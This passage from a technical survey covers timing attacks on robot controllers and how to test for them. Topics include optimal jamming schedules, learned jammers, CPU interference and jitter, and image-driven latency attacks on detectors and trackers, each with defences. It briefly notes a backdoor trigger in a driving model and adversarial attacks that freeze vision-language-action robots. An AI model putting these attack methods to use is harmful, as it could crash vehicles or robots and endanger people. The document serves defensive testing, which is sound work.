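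They simulated this system with 20 attacks in each cycle of 100 ticks, where each attack succeeded with a probability between 1% and 35%. One block of 20 attacks raised the cost most, two blocks of ten raised it much less, and attacks spread evenly over the active period had almost no effect. *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attack Scheduling with Energy Constraint over Packet-Dropping Networks*, by Qin, Li and colleagues, considers an attacker with limited energy who tries to worsen a remote estimate of a system's state. According to *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, Qin, Li and colleagues also prove that consecutive attacks are best.

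This is compatible with the frequency limit, under which splitting the same jamming time into more bursts weakens the guarantee, because the two results limit the attacker in different ways. An attacker who can destroy only a certain number of messages does best to group the losses, while one who can transmit only for a certain total time may do better with very short bursts, since one millisecond can be enough to destroy a message.

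The proof also leaves out the effect of when the block starts. In Zhang and colleagues' setting, the block can start on any tick of the active period, because the expected error depends only on the number of consecutive losses. With hold-last actuators, the start time makes a large difference, as in the water-level loop.

Average cost is also a poor indicator of whether a machine would crash. Zhang and colleagues prove that their system stays stable as long as the attacker has to rest, but "stable" means only that the variance has some upper bound. For the doubling system, 20 certain losses in a row give an error variance of about 370 billion, which is bounded but more than any real machine would survive.

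### A learned jammer against classical and learned controllers

In 2021, Huang and colleagues noted that few researchers had studied jamming attacks on reinforcement learning. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* compares classical and learned controllers under the same jamming. A self-triggered controller chooses both a command and how long to wait before sending the next one, here between one and eight ticks. Waiting saves communication but leaves the machine without feedback for longer.

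The experiments used three simulated machines: an inverted pendulum, CartPole and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. A tick lasted 0.05 s for the pendulum and 0.04 s for the others. Each machine had four controllers. One was a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which sent a command on every tick. An LQR is a classical linear feedback law that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and commands. The other three controllers were learned and self-triggered, and training rewarded them for saving communication with weights of 1, 6 and 14 respectively. The learned controllers also had run-time assurance, which switched to a classical backup when it predicted an unsafe state. Run-time assurance gives no protection during a burst, because the backup's command travels over the same blocked channel.

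The attacker was a deep Q-network that observed the machine's state. At each decision it either let the next command through or blocked the channel for one to eight ticks, while the actuator held its last command. Its reward had four parts:

- +1 if the Lyapunov function V rose, and −1 if it did not;
- a term that grew with V;
- a penalty for recent jamming;
- a bonus of 100 for a crash.

The learned controllers were trained with a crash penalty of 1,000. A crash bonus that large for the attacker would have far outweighed its penalty for jamming, leaving it little reason to jam less.

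Two simpler attackers were included for comparison. The periodic attacker blocked four ticks at every other decision. Against the classical controller, which sends on every tick, this stops about four commands in five. The greedy attacker simulated one tick with the held command and, if V would rise, blocked the channel for the full eight ticks.

### A lower bound on the number of blocked ticks

*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* also derives the smallest number of blocked ticks that could cause a crash, using a linear approximation of the machine and a Lyapunov function V. V₀ is the starting value of V, and V_crit is its lowest value on the edge of the safe region. The derivation assumes that the actuator holds the command that suits the set point, such as the thrust that keeps a quadrotor hovering.

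Let G₁ be the largest factor by which √V can grow in one tick under that held command. After N blocked ticks, √V is at most G₁ᴺ times its starting value, so V is at most V₀·G₁²ᴺ. A crash requires V to reach V_crit, and solving V₀·G₁²ᴺ ≥ V_crit for N gives

N* ≥ ⌈ ln(V_crit/V₀) / (2·ln G₁) ⌉,

where N* is the number of ticks needed for a crash and the brackets mean rounding up. For the pendulum, ln(V_crit/V₀) is 3.29 and G₁ is 1.22. The result is 3.29/(2 × 0.199) = 8.3, so at least 9 ticks, or 0.45 s.

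If every command that gets through lowers V, a gap between bursts can only help the controller. The upper bound on V therefore also covers scattered attacks, and for a given number of attacked ticks it is highest when they form a single block. This extends the grouping result to self-triggered controllers, but only for the bound. The actual V may be higher under some other schedule than under a single block.

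The experiment then blocked the classical controller from the first tick and looked for the shortest block that crashed at least 95 of 100 episodes:

| Machine | G₁ | ln(V_crit/V₀) | Lower bound (ticks) | Block that crashed at least 95% (ticks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.22 | 3.29 | 9 | 30 |
| CartPole | 1.23 | 1.02 | 3 | 30 |
| Quadrotor | 1.26 | 2.21 | 5 | More than 80 |

For the quadrotor, a block of 80 ticks crashed 91% of episodes, and the search stopped there.

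The bound is lower than the measurement because it assumes that the state grows at the fastest possible rate on every tick, which rules out a crash in fewer than 9 ticks. The measured block has to be long enough to crash almost every episode, including those that start close to upright or in a direction that grows slowly. For example, a pendulum that starts with √V at a third of the usual value needs about six more ticks even at the fastest rate. Between 9 and 30 ticks, some episodes may crash and others survive. A tester should report the crash rate for each block length, because the 95% point alone doesn't show the early failures.

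The 9-tick lower bound can also be too high for some episodes, because it uses a V₀ averaged over 100 starting states. For an episode that starts with V at four times that average, the lower bound is 5 ticks.

The assumption about the held command is a more serious weakness. In the water-level loop, the command that suits the set point is zero, which leaves the level unchanged. G₁ is then 1, and the theorem implies that no finite number of blocked ticks can cause a crash. But with a gain of 0.8, the actuator may be holding a command of −0.8 when the block begins. Starting from 0.2 cm, the level is then more than 5 cm below the set point after seven blocked ticks. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* treats the effect of other held commands as a correction that fits within the gap between the predicted and measured values. That is plausible for these three machines but not proven. A tester who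 wants a dependable minimum should calculate it from the highest starting value of V in the test and the most harmful command the actuator could be holding.

### Periodic, greedy and learned timing

The next table gives jam time per failure in seconds. The learned attacker's figures are averages over three training runs at the setting that penalised jamming most. Unless a percentage follows the figure, the attack caused a crash in every episode.

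| Machine and controller | Periodic | Greedy | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, classical | 1.400 (3%) | 1.076 (87%) | 1.136 |
| Pendulum, learned, weight 1 | 1.548 | 1.044 | 1.064 |
| Pendulum, learned, weight 6 | 1.986 | 1.076 | 1.119 |
| Pendulum, learned, weight 14 | 2.572 | 1.048 | 1.130 |
| CartPole, classical | No crashes | 0.889 (95%) | 0.876 |
| CartPole, learned, weight 1 | 0.592 | 0.890 | 0.545 |
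| CartPole, learned, weight 6 | 0.342 | 0.861 | 0.320 |
| CartPole, learned, weight 14 | 0.606 | 0.906 | 0.396 |
| Quadrotor, classical | 1.994 | 2.074 (58%) | 0.755 |
| Quadrotor, learned, weight 1 | 0.602 | 1.558 | 1.068 |
| Quadrotor, learned, weight 6 | 0.637 | 1.846 | 1.237 |
| Quadrotor, learned, weight 14 | 0.920 | 1.830 | 0.654 |

The learned attacker was the only one that crashed all 12 controllers in every episode. Jam time per failure has to be read alongside reliability, because it leaves out episodes in which the machine survived. For example, the periodic attack's 1.400 s against the classical pendulum controller comes from the 3% of episodes that ended in failure and excludes all the jamming in the other 97%.

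On the pendulum, choosing when to jam did not reduce the amount of jamming needed. The learned attacker began jamming the classical controller on the first tick and continued in a single block, much as the greedy attacker did. It did the same against CartPole's classical controller.

Timing mattered more against CartPole's learned controllers. In one example run, the attacker waited about 0.24 s while the pole drifted, then jammed the channel for 0.32 s, and the pole fell. The greedy attacker needed 0.64 s of continuous jamming to make the pole fall under the same controller.

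The largest gain was on the quadrotor with the classical controller, where learned timing needed less than 40% of the jam time of either simpler attack. The learned attacker needed 31 ticks to crash 95% of episodes, while a single block of jamming from the first tick had not reached that rate after 80. On average it split its jamming into 1.79 blocks, even though the bound favours a single one. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* attributes this to the quadrotor's three ways of failing, which are tilting too far, drifting too far sideways and drifting too far vertically. Hold-last could also contribute, because an attacker can briefly open the channel to let a strong correction through, then jam again so that the actuator holds it. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

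Periodic pulses nevertheless beat learned timing on two of the quadrotor's learned controllers (0.602 s against 1.068 s, and 0.637 s against 1.237 s). According to the paper, the pulses happened to match the intervals at which these controllers sent commands. The learned attacker's reward also encouraged it to jam near the set point, where jamming achieved little. Its results varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.868 s and 0.750 s, so some runs may have found much better attacks than others. A tester looking for the worst case should train several attackers and keep the most harmful one, because averaging over training runs hides the worst case.

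The periodic attack used only one pattern. If that pattern could beat a trained attacker by luck, a search over burst lengths and the intervals between bursts might find a better one, and it would take little compute. The search might also narrow the gap on the classical quadrotor controller.

Attackers did not need precise information to crash the quadrotor's learned controller with weight 14. Newly trained attackers that received noisy measurements or only positions still caused a crash every time, with jam times between 0.47 and 0.68 s. The attacker with moderate noise needed 0.471 s, less than the 0.654 s needed with perfect information. Noise cannot make the best possible attack stronger, so 0.654 s is not the least jamming that can crash this controller. Other jam times in the table may also be above the minimum.

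### Are learned controllers more fragile?

Whether learned controllers are more fragile than classical ones depends on the machine. On the pendulum, the learned attacker needed 1.136 s to crash the classical controller and between 1.064 and 1.130 s to crash the learned ones. These differences are about as large as the variation between training runs, so they are weak evidence that the controllers differ in fragility.

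On CartPole, the learned controllers crashed after 38% to 63% less jamming than the classical one. The controller with weight 6 crashed after the least jamming, 0.320 s, but it also falls over in 31% of episodes without any attack, so its 100% crash rate cannot all be due to the attacker. The attack probably did cause most of the crashes, because the jam time was exactly one block of eight ticks in every training run. To check this, a tester can count how many episodes without an attack have already failed by the time the attacked ones crash. If most of the failures without an attack come many seconds later, they explain little of the result.

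On the quadrotor, two of the three learned controllers look tougher than the classical one under attacks with learned timing, but all three look much weaker under periodic pulses. Under the most efficient attack on each controller, the classical one crashes after 0.755 s of jamming and the learned ones after 0.602, 0.637 and 0.654 s. The learned controllers therefore crash with 13% to 20% less jamming, a modest difference given how much the attackers' results varied.

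Periodic pulses produced the clearest contrast between classical and learned controllers. They crashed every learned controller in every episode, but almost never crashed the classical controller on the pendulum and never did on CartPole. A tester who used only this attack would conclude that learned controllers are far more fragile, even though there was almost no difference under the learned attacker on the pendulum.

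Even this contrast may have little to do with learning. The classical controllers sent a command every 0.04 or 0.05 s, while the learned ones waited between 0.087 and 0.398 s on average. When one command gets through between two bursts, a controller that sends on every tick is more likely to have a fresh one ready. Separating the effect of learning from that of sparse communication would require testing a classical self-triggered controller and a learned controller that sends on every tick. Waiting time does not explain every difference, however, because on CartPole the controller with weight 6 sent commands more often than the one with weight 14 but crashed after less jamming.

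### Lost messages in robot teams

In a team, the attacker can also choose whose messages to block. Four robots that all send messages to each other have 12 one-way links, which gives 4,096 combinations of blocked links on every tick.

Nguyen, Guirguis and Atia (2014), in *A Unifying Approach for the Identification of Application-driven Stealthy Attacks on Mobile CPS*, simulated this kind of selective interference. Two robots searched a 10-by-10 grid for two targets. The robots followed digital pheromones, which are numbers on a shared map that attract robots to areas of interest and repel them from places just visited. They exchanged maps after each move. If a message was lost, the receiver kept its old map and let the values fade, so old information had less and less influence.

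The attacker knew the full state of the system. On each tick it could block the message in one direction, in both or in neither, and it received a fixed penalty for each message blocked. It learned when to attack by estimating the long-term value of each choice from simulated runs. With a penalty of 1.5 per message, it blocked nothing on 67.3% of ticks, one message on 29.8% and both on 2.9%. The robots still took about 40% longer to find the targets. With a penalty of 5, it blocked nothing on 89.4% of ticks, and the robots took about 10% longer.

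The search time may understate the harm because a run also ended when both robots entered the same cell, and such a run can be short. This counted as a collision and earned the attacker a large reward. The attacker also exploited differences between the links. When the penalty for blocking was 1 in one direction and 5 in the other, it blocked only the lower-penalty direction on 31.4% of ticks and only the higher-penalty direction on 1.4%.

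Nguyen and colleagues' robots followed a fixed rule, so the results do not show how learned team policies respond. The direction in which messages are blocked is likely to matter for learned policies too, as a small example shows. Two robots approach a narrow doorway at 1 m/s. Robot A is 2.0 m from the doorway and robot B is 1.8 m from it, and each has learned to go first if it is nearer. If the attacker has blocked B's messages to A for the last 0.5 s, A's latest data put B 2.3 m from the doorway, so both robots enter. If the attacker has blocked A's messages to B instead, B's latest data put A 2.5 m from the doorway, so B correctly goes first and A gives way. Blocking both directions has the same result as blocking only B's messages, but the attacker must block twice as many messages.

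A tester can therefore begin by blocking one direction at a time, with bursts of different lengths. The four-robot team has 12 one-way links to test this way, instead of thousands of combinations. If the robots pass on each other's messages, the test should also include a robot that drops some of the messages it should forward. Cetinkaya and colleagues describe attacks in which such a node behaves normally for long periods to avoid detection.

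Which link is most harmful to block depends on what the receiver does with the messages as well as on how easy the link is to block. In an example from Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, an attacker had 20 attacks to divide between the channels of two systems. Without control, the first system was stable and the second grew by a factor of 1.2 per tick. The attacker's best division was 2 attacks on the first and 18 on the second. When the second system's growth factor was 1.5, the attacker did best to use all 20 on it.

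In longer tests, a trained attacker can choose which links to block. Zhang, Fan and Fu (2025), in *Optimal DoS attack scheduling against multi-systems remote state estimation*, use reinforcement learning to train an attacker that cannot attack every channel at once. It chooses channels based on how long ago each one last delivered a message. They prove that an optimal policy of this form exists for an attacker who knows the systems' models and sees which messages arrive, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The time since the last message is still a useful input for a jammer that targets a team, because the size of this input stays small however complex the messages are. A jammer that targets a learned team may also need the robots' positions as input, since in the doorway example the same half-second of blocking would be harmless if the robots were 20 m apart.

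The tester should also run the team with every message blocked throughout. If performance barely changes, the policy makes little use of communication, and an attacker may gain little from selective blocking. If the team does worse under selective blocking than with no messages, the robots probably rely too heavily on old messages.

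## Testing slow computation and irregular execution

A controller can act late even when every measurement arrives on time and every command gets through. The computer that runs the policy usually runs other programs, and one of them may take processor time or memory access that the policy needs. A crafted image can also make the perception software do far more work than usual. To take processor time or memory access, an attacker needs a program running on the robot, while a crafted image may only have to appear in the camera's view.

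### Deadlines on a shared processor

The computation in each tick has a deadline, usually the end of the tick. If it finishes at time f and the deadline is d, the slack is d − f, and negative slack means a missed deadline. If the actuator accepts new commands only once per tick and uses hold-last, a command that is even 1 ms late leaves the old one in force for a whole extra tick.

Engineers check deadlines by calculating a task's worst-case response time R, the longest it can take from the moment it is ready to run until it finishes. On a single processor core where more important tasks interrupt less important ones,

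R = C + Σ ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉·Cⱼ.

C is the task's own worst-case computing time, and the sum covers every higher-priority task j, which runs for Cⱼ once every Tⱼ. The brackets mean rounding up. Because R is on both sides, the calculation starts with R = C and repeats until the result stops changing.

*Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sain, Adhikary and Dey, 2026) gives an example in which a control task needs 3 ms of computing time in every 10 ms, and a more important task needs 1 ms in every 5 ms. The formula gives R = 3 + 1 = 4 ms, so the control task has 6 ms of slack. If its computing time rises to 8 ms, R becomes exactly 10 ms and the task still meets its deadline. At 9 ms, the more important task interrupts it three times, R rises to 12 ms, and the control task misses its deadline.

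The formula assumes C is known, but an attacker can make that assumption false. Most robot computers have several cores that share memory and other hardware. Priorities decide which task runs on a core, but they don't stop a program on another core from competing for memory and slowing the controller down.

*Chronos* (Li, Wang and Zhang, 2021) presented this kind of interference as an attack on autonomous vehicles. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a task without special privileges caused drones and autonomous vehicles to lose control, without needing a software vulnerability. The attacker only has to get an ordinary program running on the vehicle's computer. *Chronos* is a three-page paper, but members of the same group continued the work. *PolyRhythm* (Li, Sudvarg and colleagues, 2022) presented an attack template that competes for several shared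 resources and tunes itself to the computer it runs on. *Demo* (Li, Sudvarg and colleagues, 2024), a later demonstration, reported a drone crash and position estimates that were wrong by 1.5 m on average.

These results show that interference can affect the physical machine, but they don't give a failure rate that applies to other controllers. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Performance Interference*, point out that earlier studies mostly measured how much delay interference can cause, and that less is known about its physical effects. A tester therefore needs to measure both delay and physical effects in the same run. The tester can run a memory-heavy program beside the controller on the test computer and record when each tick's computation starts and finishes, along with the machine's motion.

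### Irregular execution without a missed deadline

A deadline check can miss an attack that only makes execution irregular. Suppose a policy measures a motor's position error each time it runs, and sets the motor's speed to −60 times that error per second. If the next run comes h seconds later, the error will have been multiplied by 1 − 60h. When the policy runs every 20 ms, this factor is −0.2, and the motor settles quickly.

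Now suppose the policy alternates between running at the start of a tick and running 18 ms into it. It still runs once per tick and meets every deadline, but the gaps between runs alternate between 38 ms and 2 ms. The long gap multiplies the error by −1.28 and the short one by 0.88, so the error grows by about 13% every two ticks. Jitter causes this growth, because if the policy ran 18 ms into every tick, the gaps would all be 20 ms and the motor would settle as before.

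A program can create jitter by using too little processor time as well as too much. *Butterfly Attack* describes a scenario in which a less critical task uses less time than its allowance. This shifts the times at which other tasks run and can destabilise a critical controller. A limit on the task's maximum processor time doesn't prevent this, because the task never reaches the limit.

Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-One Attack*, tested jitter against a learned controller. They reasoned that real-time schedulers usually guarantee one execution per period but not equal gaps between executions. Their attacker could therefore shift when the policy ran, within a bound, as well as add noise to the observations. An outer search runs candidates and compares their rewards without using gradients, while an inner search uses the policy network's gradients to find harmful disturbances.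 The outer search suits jitter because execution time is not normally an input to the network, so the network has no gradient with respect to it.

The test used Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, with a policy trained using the strongest defence known at the time. With observation noise alone, the attack degraded performance 195% more than the previous best attack. Adding jitter raised this to 522%.

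These percentages compare drops in reward. If the previous best attack lowered the reward by D, the Zero-One Attack lowered it by 2.95·D, or by 6.22·D with jitter. The size of D matters a great deal, as two invented cases for a robot that normally scores 5,000 show:

| Attack | Score if D = 200 | Score if D = 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous best attack | 4,800 | 4,200 |
| Zero-One, observation noise only | 4,410 | 2,640 |
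| Zero-One, observation noise and jitter | 3,756 | 24 |

The same percentages could describe a robot that runs somewhat more slowly or one that hardly moves forward. A strong defence also makes the percentages larger by making D small. Adding jitter roughly doubled the drop in reward (6.22/2.95 = 2.1), but the 522% figure is the combined effect of jitter and noise. A tester should add a run with jitter alone and report the raw scores and the jitter bound in milliseconds. The policy's ordinary jitter, such as the 6 ms of variation on Wu and colleagues' robot, is a sensible starting point.

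### How an image creates extra work

Latency attacks on perception exploit software that takes longer when it finds more in an image. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls the common mechanism intermediate-work amplification, in which an input of ordinary size makes some stage inside the software handle many more items than usual.

An object detector first proposes many candidate boxes, often several for the same car. A filtering step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the duplicates. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides NMS into four tasks: discard boxes with low confidence, sort the rest by probability, calculate how much each pair overlaps, and remove the redundant ones. Calculating the overlaps takes the most computation, because 100 boxes form 4,950 pairs and 20,000 boxes form about 200 million. An attacker can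 therefore slow the filter with an image that makes the detector propose thousands of objects that don't exist.

Most driving systems pass the remaining boxes to a tracker, which follows each object across frames. The tracker predicts where every known object should be and compares these predictions with the new detections. With M tracks and N detections, it builds a table with M·N entries and searches for the best matching. It also keeps unmatched tracks for a while in case an object is only hidden. If it keeps them for 30 frames and receives up to 300 false detections per frame, it can accumulate 9,000 tracks. An attack can therefore slow the tracker more and more over many frames, and the tracker may stay slow for a while after the false detections stop.

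Queues can add further delay. Suppose images arrive 30 times a second and an attack slows processing to 50 ms per image. If the software processes every image in order, the result for an image that arrives 2 s into the attack comes out about 1.05 s later. If the attack ends at that 2 s mark, 20 images are waiting, and clearing them takes another 2 s at a normal processing time of 25 ms per image. Software that always takes the newest image would produce each result less than about 85 ms after its image arrived, but it would skip one image in three during the attack.

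### Attacks on detection, tracking and shared perception

*Overload* measured normal processing times of 16.4 and 11.5 ms for two versions of the detector YOLOv5 on a Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and similar devices. Attacked images took about 13 and 11 times as long, roughly 210 and 130 ms. The slowdown depended on the hardware.

*SlowTrack* (2023) targets the tracker as well as the detector by altering camera images digitally. As Gu and colleagues report, the tracking stage took 453.8 times as long on average, and the whole camera pipeline took 28.4 times as long. The two figures differ because tracking is normally a small part of the work. If a stage normally takes a share p of the total time and becomes A times slower, the pipeline slows by a factor of

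1 + p·(A − 1).

SlowTrack's figures are consistent with a share of about 6%, but this estimate is rough because both figures are averages. In a driving simulator running Baidu's Apollo software, the attack made the car crash in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks.

The slowdown was much smaller in a different set-up. Gu and colleagues cite measurements of SlowTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin running the tracker ByteTrack. The attack raised the average number of tracks from 20.5 to 1,677.7 and the tracking time from 3.27 to 139.90 ms, which is about 43 times as long and still enough to miss most deadlines. It also cut the tracking accuracy score from 57.19 to 1.08, making the tracker's output nearly useless.

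Collision rates under attacks like this are hard to interpret because a false track may make a car brake or swerve even if it arrives on time. A tester can separate the two effects in a simulator by running the scene twice more, once with the attacked output delivered without the extra delay and once with the normal output delivered late. If only the late normal output causes a crash, the slowdown is responsible.

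*SlowPerception* (2024) created false objects with a projector. In the physical tests, a camera filmed from the viewpoint of a car that was driving, slowing down or turning. Processing the images took 2.5 s on average, compared with 0.03 s normally, and a car at 10 m/s travels 25 m in that time. The tracker held 1,918 tracks on average, and tracking accounted for 99% of the processing time and NMS for 1%. The 97% collision rate that Gu and colleagues report comes from a simulator, not from tests with real cars.

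Some newer detectors do not use NMS, and *TrackFlood* (2026) tests whether this prevents the slowdown. On a Jetson AGX Orin, the attack changed the detectors' running time by no more than 1%, because they always evaluate a fixed number of possible objects. The tracker that processes their output still slowed down. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels, the pipeline with ByteTrack took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long and met every 33 ms deadline. With changes of up to 32 levels, a pipeline with another tracker, OC-SORT, took up to 13.54 times as long and missed every deadline. The size of the pixel changes is therefore as important in the attack budget as the number of attacked frames.

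CP-FREEZER attacks cars that share sensor data by radio to see around obstacles. The attacker sends crafted data to the other cars, which then take much longer to combine it with their own. Gu and colleagues report that processing took over 90 times as long, more than 3 s per frame, and that the attack succeeded every time on a testbed with a real vehicle. The attacker doesn't need a program on the victim's computer or a projector, but the victim has to accept the attacker's messages. A receiver that rejects unknown senders would stop an outsider, but not an attacker who has taken over a trusted car.

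### When a slowdown matters

A short stage can slow down by a larger factor than a long one before the robot misses its deadline. If a robot runs at 20 ticks a second and its computation normally takes 25 ms, each 50 ms tick has 25 ms of slack. If only one stage slows down, the largest slowdown factor that still meets the deadline is 1 + (slack ÷ that stage's normal time).

| Stage | Normal time (ms) | Largest slowdown within 50 ms | Largest slowdown within 33 ms |
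|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the image | 6 | 5.2 times | 2.3 times |
| Detector network | 14 | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |
| Box filtering | 0.5 | 51 times | 17 times |
| Tracking | 1.5 | 17.7 times | 6.3 times |
| Policy | 3 | 9.3 times | 3.7 times |

An attack that makes box filtering 20 times slower raises the total to 34.5 ms, and the robot still meets its 50 ms deadline. The same slowdown in tracking raises the total to 53.5 ms, and the robot misses it. With a 33 ms deadline, it would miss in both cases. Knowing that an attack slowed one stage by a factor of 20 is therefore not enough to judge the danger.

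In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis and colleagues questioned whether attacks on box filtering cause serious delays in practice. They re-evaluated four published attacks, including *Overload*, using the EVADE framework, which covered seven hardware platforms and 15 YOLO models. The attacks did not produce the claimed slowdowns. As Gu and colleagues explain, the attacks also failed to transfer to other YOLO versions or model sizes. An attacker would therefore have to know exactly which detector the victim uses, which is a demanding requirement under "Knowledge" in the threat-model form.

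The re-evaluation compared NMS run time with latency budgets of 100 to 500 ms. On a graphics processor (GPU), which handles many pairs at once, no attack could make NMS take even 100 ms, because the detector limits how many candidates it passes on. On an ordinary processor, an attack could push NMS to 2 s with YOLOv5, which passes on up to 25,000 candidates, but NMS stayed below 500 ms with YOLOv8, whose limit is 8,000.

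Gu and colleagues note that the GPU result is a calculation. Monteuuis and colleagues timed NMS, the box-filtering stage, on artificial sets of boxes and did not measure every attack on every platform. The result is still credible because no attack can make NMS take longer than it does on the largest possible set of boxes. But the result covers only NMS, which caused only 1% of the delay in SlowPerception's physical tests.

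A budget of 100 ms is also generous for a fast controller. At 50 ticks a second, it spans five ticks, and in the water-level loop with a gain of 0.8, increasing the delay from one tick to two caused growing swings. Gu and colleagues report that the strongest version of an attack called Groundswell raised the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000 and the total time on a GPU from 15.2 to 41.4 ms. The number of candidate pairs rose by a factor of roughly 36,000, while the time rose by a factor of only 2.7. The increase of 26 ms is well within the 100 ms budget but longer than one 20 ms tick. The tester should therefore compare the slowdown with the delay that the controller can tolerate, rather than with a general-purpose budget.

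Gu and colleagues recommend recording how far the share of missed deadlines rises above its normal level. They prefer this difference to a ratio because a well-designed system normally misses almost no deadlines, which makes the ratio huge or undefined. They also suggest recording the longest run of consecutive misses, the largest overrun, the backlog when the attack ends and the recovery time. The longest run of misses is especially useful for a controller with hold-last because it can be compared directly with the burst lengths in the jamming tests.

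### Slow robot policies and stopped robots

Vision-language-action policies can also slow down if they produce text before acting. They write one token (a short piece of text) at a time, so longer answers take longer. According to Gu and colleagues, attacks called Verbose Images made the answers of four general vision-language models about eight times as long on average. Those models did not control robots, but if a robot's policy normally writes 40 tokens at 10 ms each before it moves, an answer eight times as long would raise the wait from 0.4 to 3.2 s. A policy that always outputs the same number of action values gives an attacker less opportunity to lengthen its output.

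Many attacks described as denial of service on these policies do not slow them down at all. Gu and colleagues classify them separately:

- FreezeVLA uses an adversarial image to make a robot ignore its instructions. It froze the robot in 76.2% of cases on average, across three policies, but its evaluation did not show any increase in computation.
- Semantic-DoS plays short phrases that sound like safety warnings, so that the robot stops to protect people. It succeeded in up to 98.3% of cases, again without extra computation.
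- Other attacks make the robot carry out the wrong movements until the task fails. Any effect on speed is a hypothesis.

Gu and colleagues found only one attack on embodied systems that met their definition of a latency attack. It plants a backdoor in a driving model during training, so that a certain reflection in the camera image makes the model write abnormally long responses.

A token limit stops an endless answer but has no effect on a policy that quickly outputs a command to stand still, so it matters which of the two stopped the robot. To tell them apart, the tester can record the inference time, token count and robot's movement on every tick. If the robot stops while the inference time and token count stay normal, the attack has changed the policy's output rather than its speed.

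### Limiting the work that enters a stage

The most direct defence against an inflated workload is to limit how many items a stage may process. The placement of this limit is crucial. Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps, which restrict the items entering a stage, from emission caps, which restrict the results leaving it.

In the re-evaluation of NMS attacks, one defence lowered the maximum number of detections from 300 to 10, and the number of boxes under attack fell from 152–300 to 6–8. However, the software applies this limit after NMS has finished, so the drop is not evidence that NMS ran faster. The limit does reduce the number of detections the tracker receives in each frame, but tracks can still accumulate over time, and SlowTrack remained effective with a limit of 500 detections.

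A defence called TrackShield instead limits the number of tracks and detections that enter each matching step, before the tracker builds its table. The limits are set at the 99th percentile of the counts in normal operation, so they can take effect without an attack in the busiest 1% of cases, which may be when the robot most needs to see everything. A tester should run crowded scenes with the limits on and count the real objects that disappear.

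A limit also protects only its own stage. In one experiment with TrackShield, the matching step stayed within its limit, but an earlier step that compares the appearance of objects did not. The tester has to time the whole pipeline, even if every individual limit holds.

Training object detectors to resist latency attacks can also help. In *Can't Slow Me Down*, Gu and colleagues report that this training raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second on a Jetson Orin NX, or from about 77 to 23 ms per frame. Cleaning the image before detection also removed the false boxes in the NMS re-evaluation, but the attackers had not adapted to the cleaning. In a related setting, attackers who did adapt defeated all twelve cleaning methods tested. Unlike an admission cap, training and cleaning do not guarantee a maximum processing time, so the tester has to train a new attacker against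 the defended system.

### Reserving processor time

Temporal isolation is one defence against a hostile program on the same computer, which limits on perception do not stop. It keeps untrusted and critical tasks apart in time. Sain and colleagues describe a version that blocks untrusted tasks for a period after the critical task finishes, but they warn that this can waste processor time when there are many tasks. Even with time reserved on one core, programs on other cores can still compete for memory, which Chronos and PolyRhythm exploit. The isolation test therefore has to include heavy load on every other core.

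Reserved time doesn't remove jitter by itself. The controller can do that by measuring at the start of each tick and sending the command at a fixed later moment, but the wait adds delay. Sain and colleagues model this effect. If a command takes effect δ seconds into a tick of length T, the machine follows the previous command for δ seconds and the new one for the remaining T − δ. For the motor with a 20 ms tick, this gives

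x(k+1) = x(k) − 60·δ·x(k−1) − 60·(T − δ)·x(k).

The motor settles if δ is below 16.7 ms, so a fixed wait of 10 ms would make the loop stable. With a fixed wait of 18 ms, the motor's swings grow by about 4% per tick, so removing the jitter would not make the loop stable.

### Hiding the schedule by shifting it

An attacker's program can also use the schedule to choose when to attack. Periodic tasks repeat in a fixed pattern, and a lower-priority task can infer part of that pattern from when other tasks interrupt it. In the attack that Sain and colleagues study, the program uses this to predict when a control task will finish, then overwrites the command in memory before the computer sends it to the actuator. This is a strategically timed attack on commands in which the attacker learns the timing from the processor instead of from the machine's motion.

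Their defence, SecureRT, delays the control task by different amounts on different ticks, so that the untrusted programs have less chance to run between the calculation of a command and its transmission. It calculates the delays in advance in three steps:

1. Find the longest delay at which every task still meets its deadline.
2. Find the longest delay that raises the control cost by no more than 5%. The cost is a weighted sum of squared errors and commands.
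3. Choose a sequence of delays within both limits that minimises the time during which an untrusted task could overwrite a command.

In the earlier example with a 10 ms period, every task still met its deadline when the control task started 6 ms late, but the control cost rose by about 7.5%, from roughly 132.7 to 142.6. A 3 ms delay, the longest within the limit, raised it by about 4.2%.

A larger case study ran three vehicle controllers and three untrusted tasks on one core of a Raspberry Pi. One controller, which kept a vehicle on its path, ran every 20 ms. SecureRT delayed its successive runs by a repeating pattern of 8, 0, 5, 0, 5, 8, 5, 0, 5 and 0 ms, averaging 3.6 ms. This cut the estimated time available to the attacker from 45 to 18 ms in every 200 ms. In a 3 s test, false commands steadily raised the control cost without SecureRT, but the cost stayed close to normal with it.

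In the same test, random delays did not prevent the damage, but the comparison favoured SecureRT because the random delays could last up to 13 ms, while SecureRT's were at most 8 ms. Random delays with the same 8 ms limit might have done better.

The defence is also limited because it starts only after a detector flags the attack, so the first false commands get through. The new pattern repeats every 200 ms, and an attacker who worked out the old schedule may be able to work out the new one. Sain and colleagues leave it to future work to design delays that adapt to such an attacker.

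All three controllers were classical, and Sain and colleagues recalculated the feedback law for each delay. A learned policy has no such formula, so the tester has to run it at every candidate delay and measure how much performance falls. The tester should also repeat the interference tests with the defence switched on, because deliberate delay uses up slack. In the 10 ms example, a 3 ms delay cuts the slack from 6 ms to 3 ms, and a 6 ms delay would leave none, so even the slightest interference could make the controller miss its deadline.

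## Testing delayed rewards while the controller is learning

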